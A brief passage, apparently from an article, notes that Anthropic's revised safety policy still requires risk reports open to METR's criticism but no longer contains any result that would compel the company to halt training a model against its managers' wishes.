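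Anthropic's revised policy is still strict in places. It requires the company to publish risk reports that METR may criticise, and METR criticised one within three months. But the policy no longer includes any result that would force Anthropic to stop training a model against its managers' wishes.
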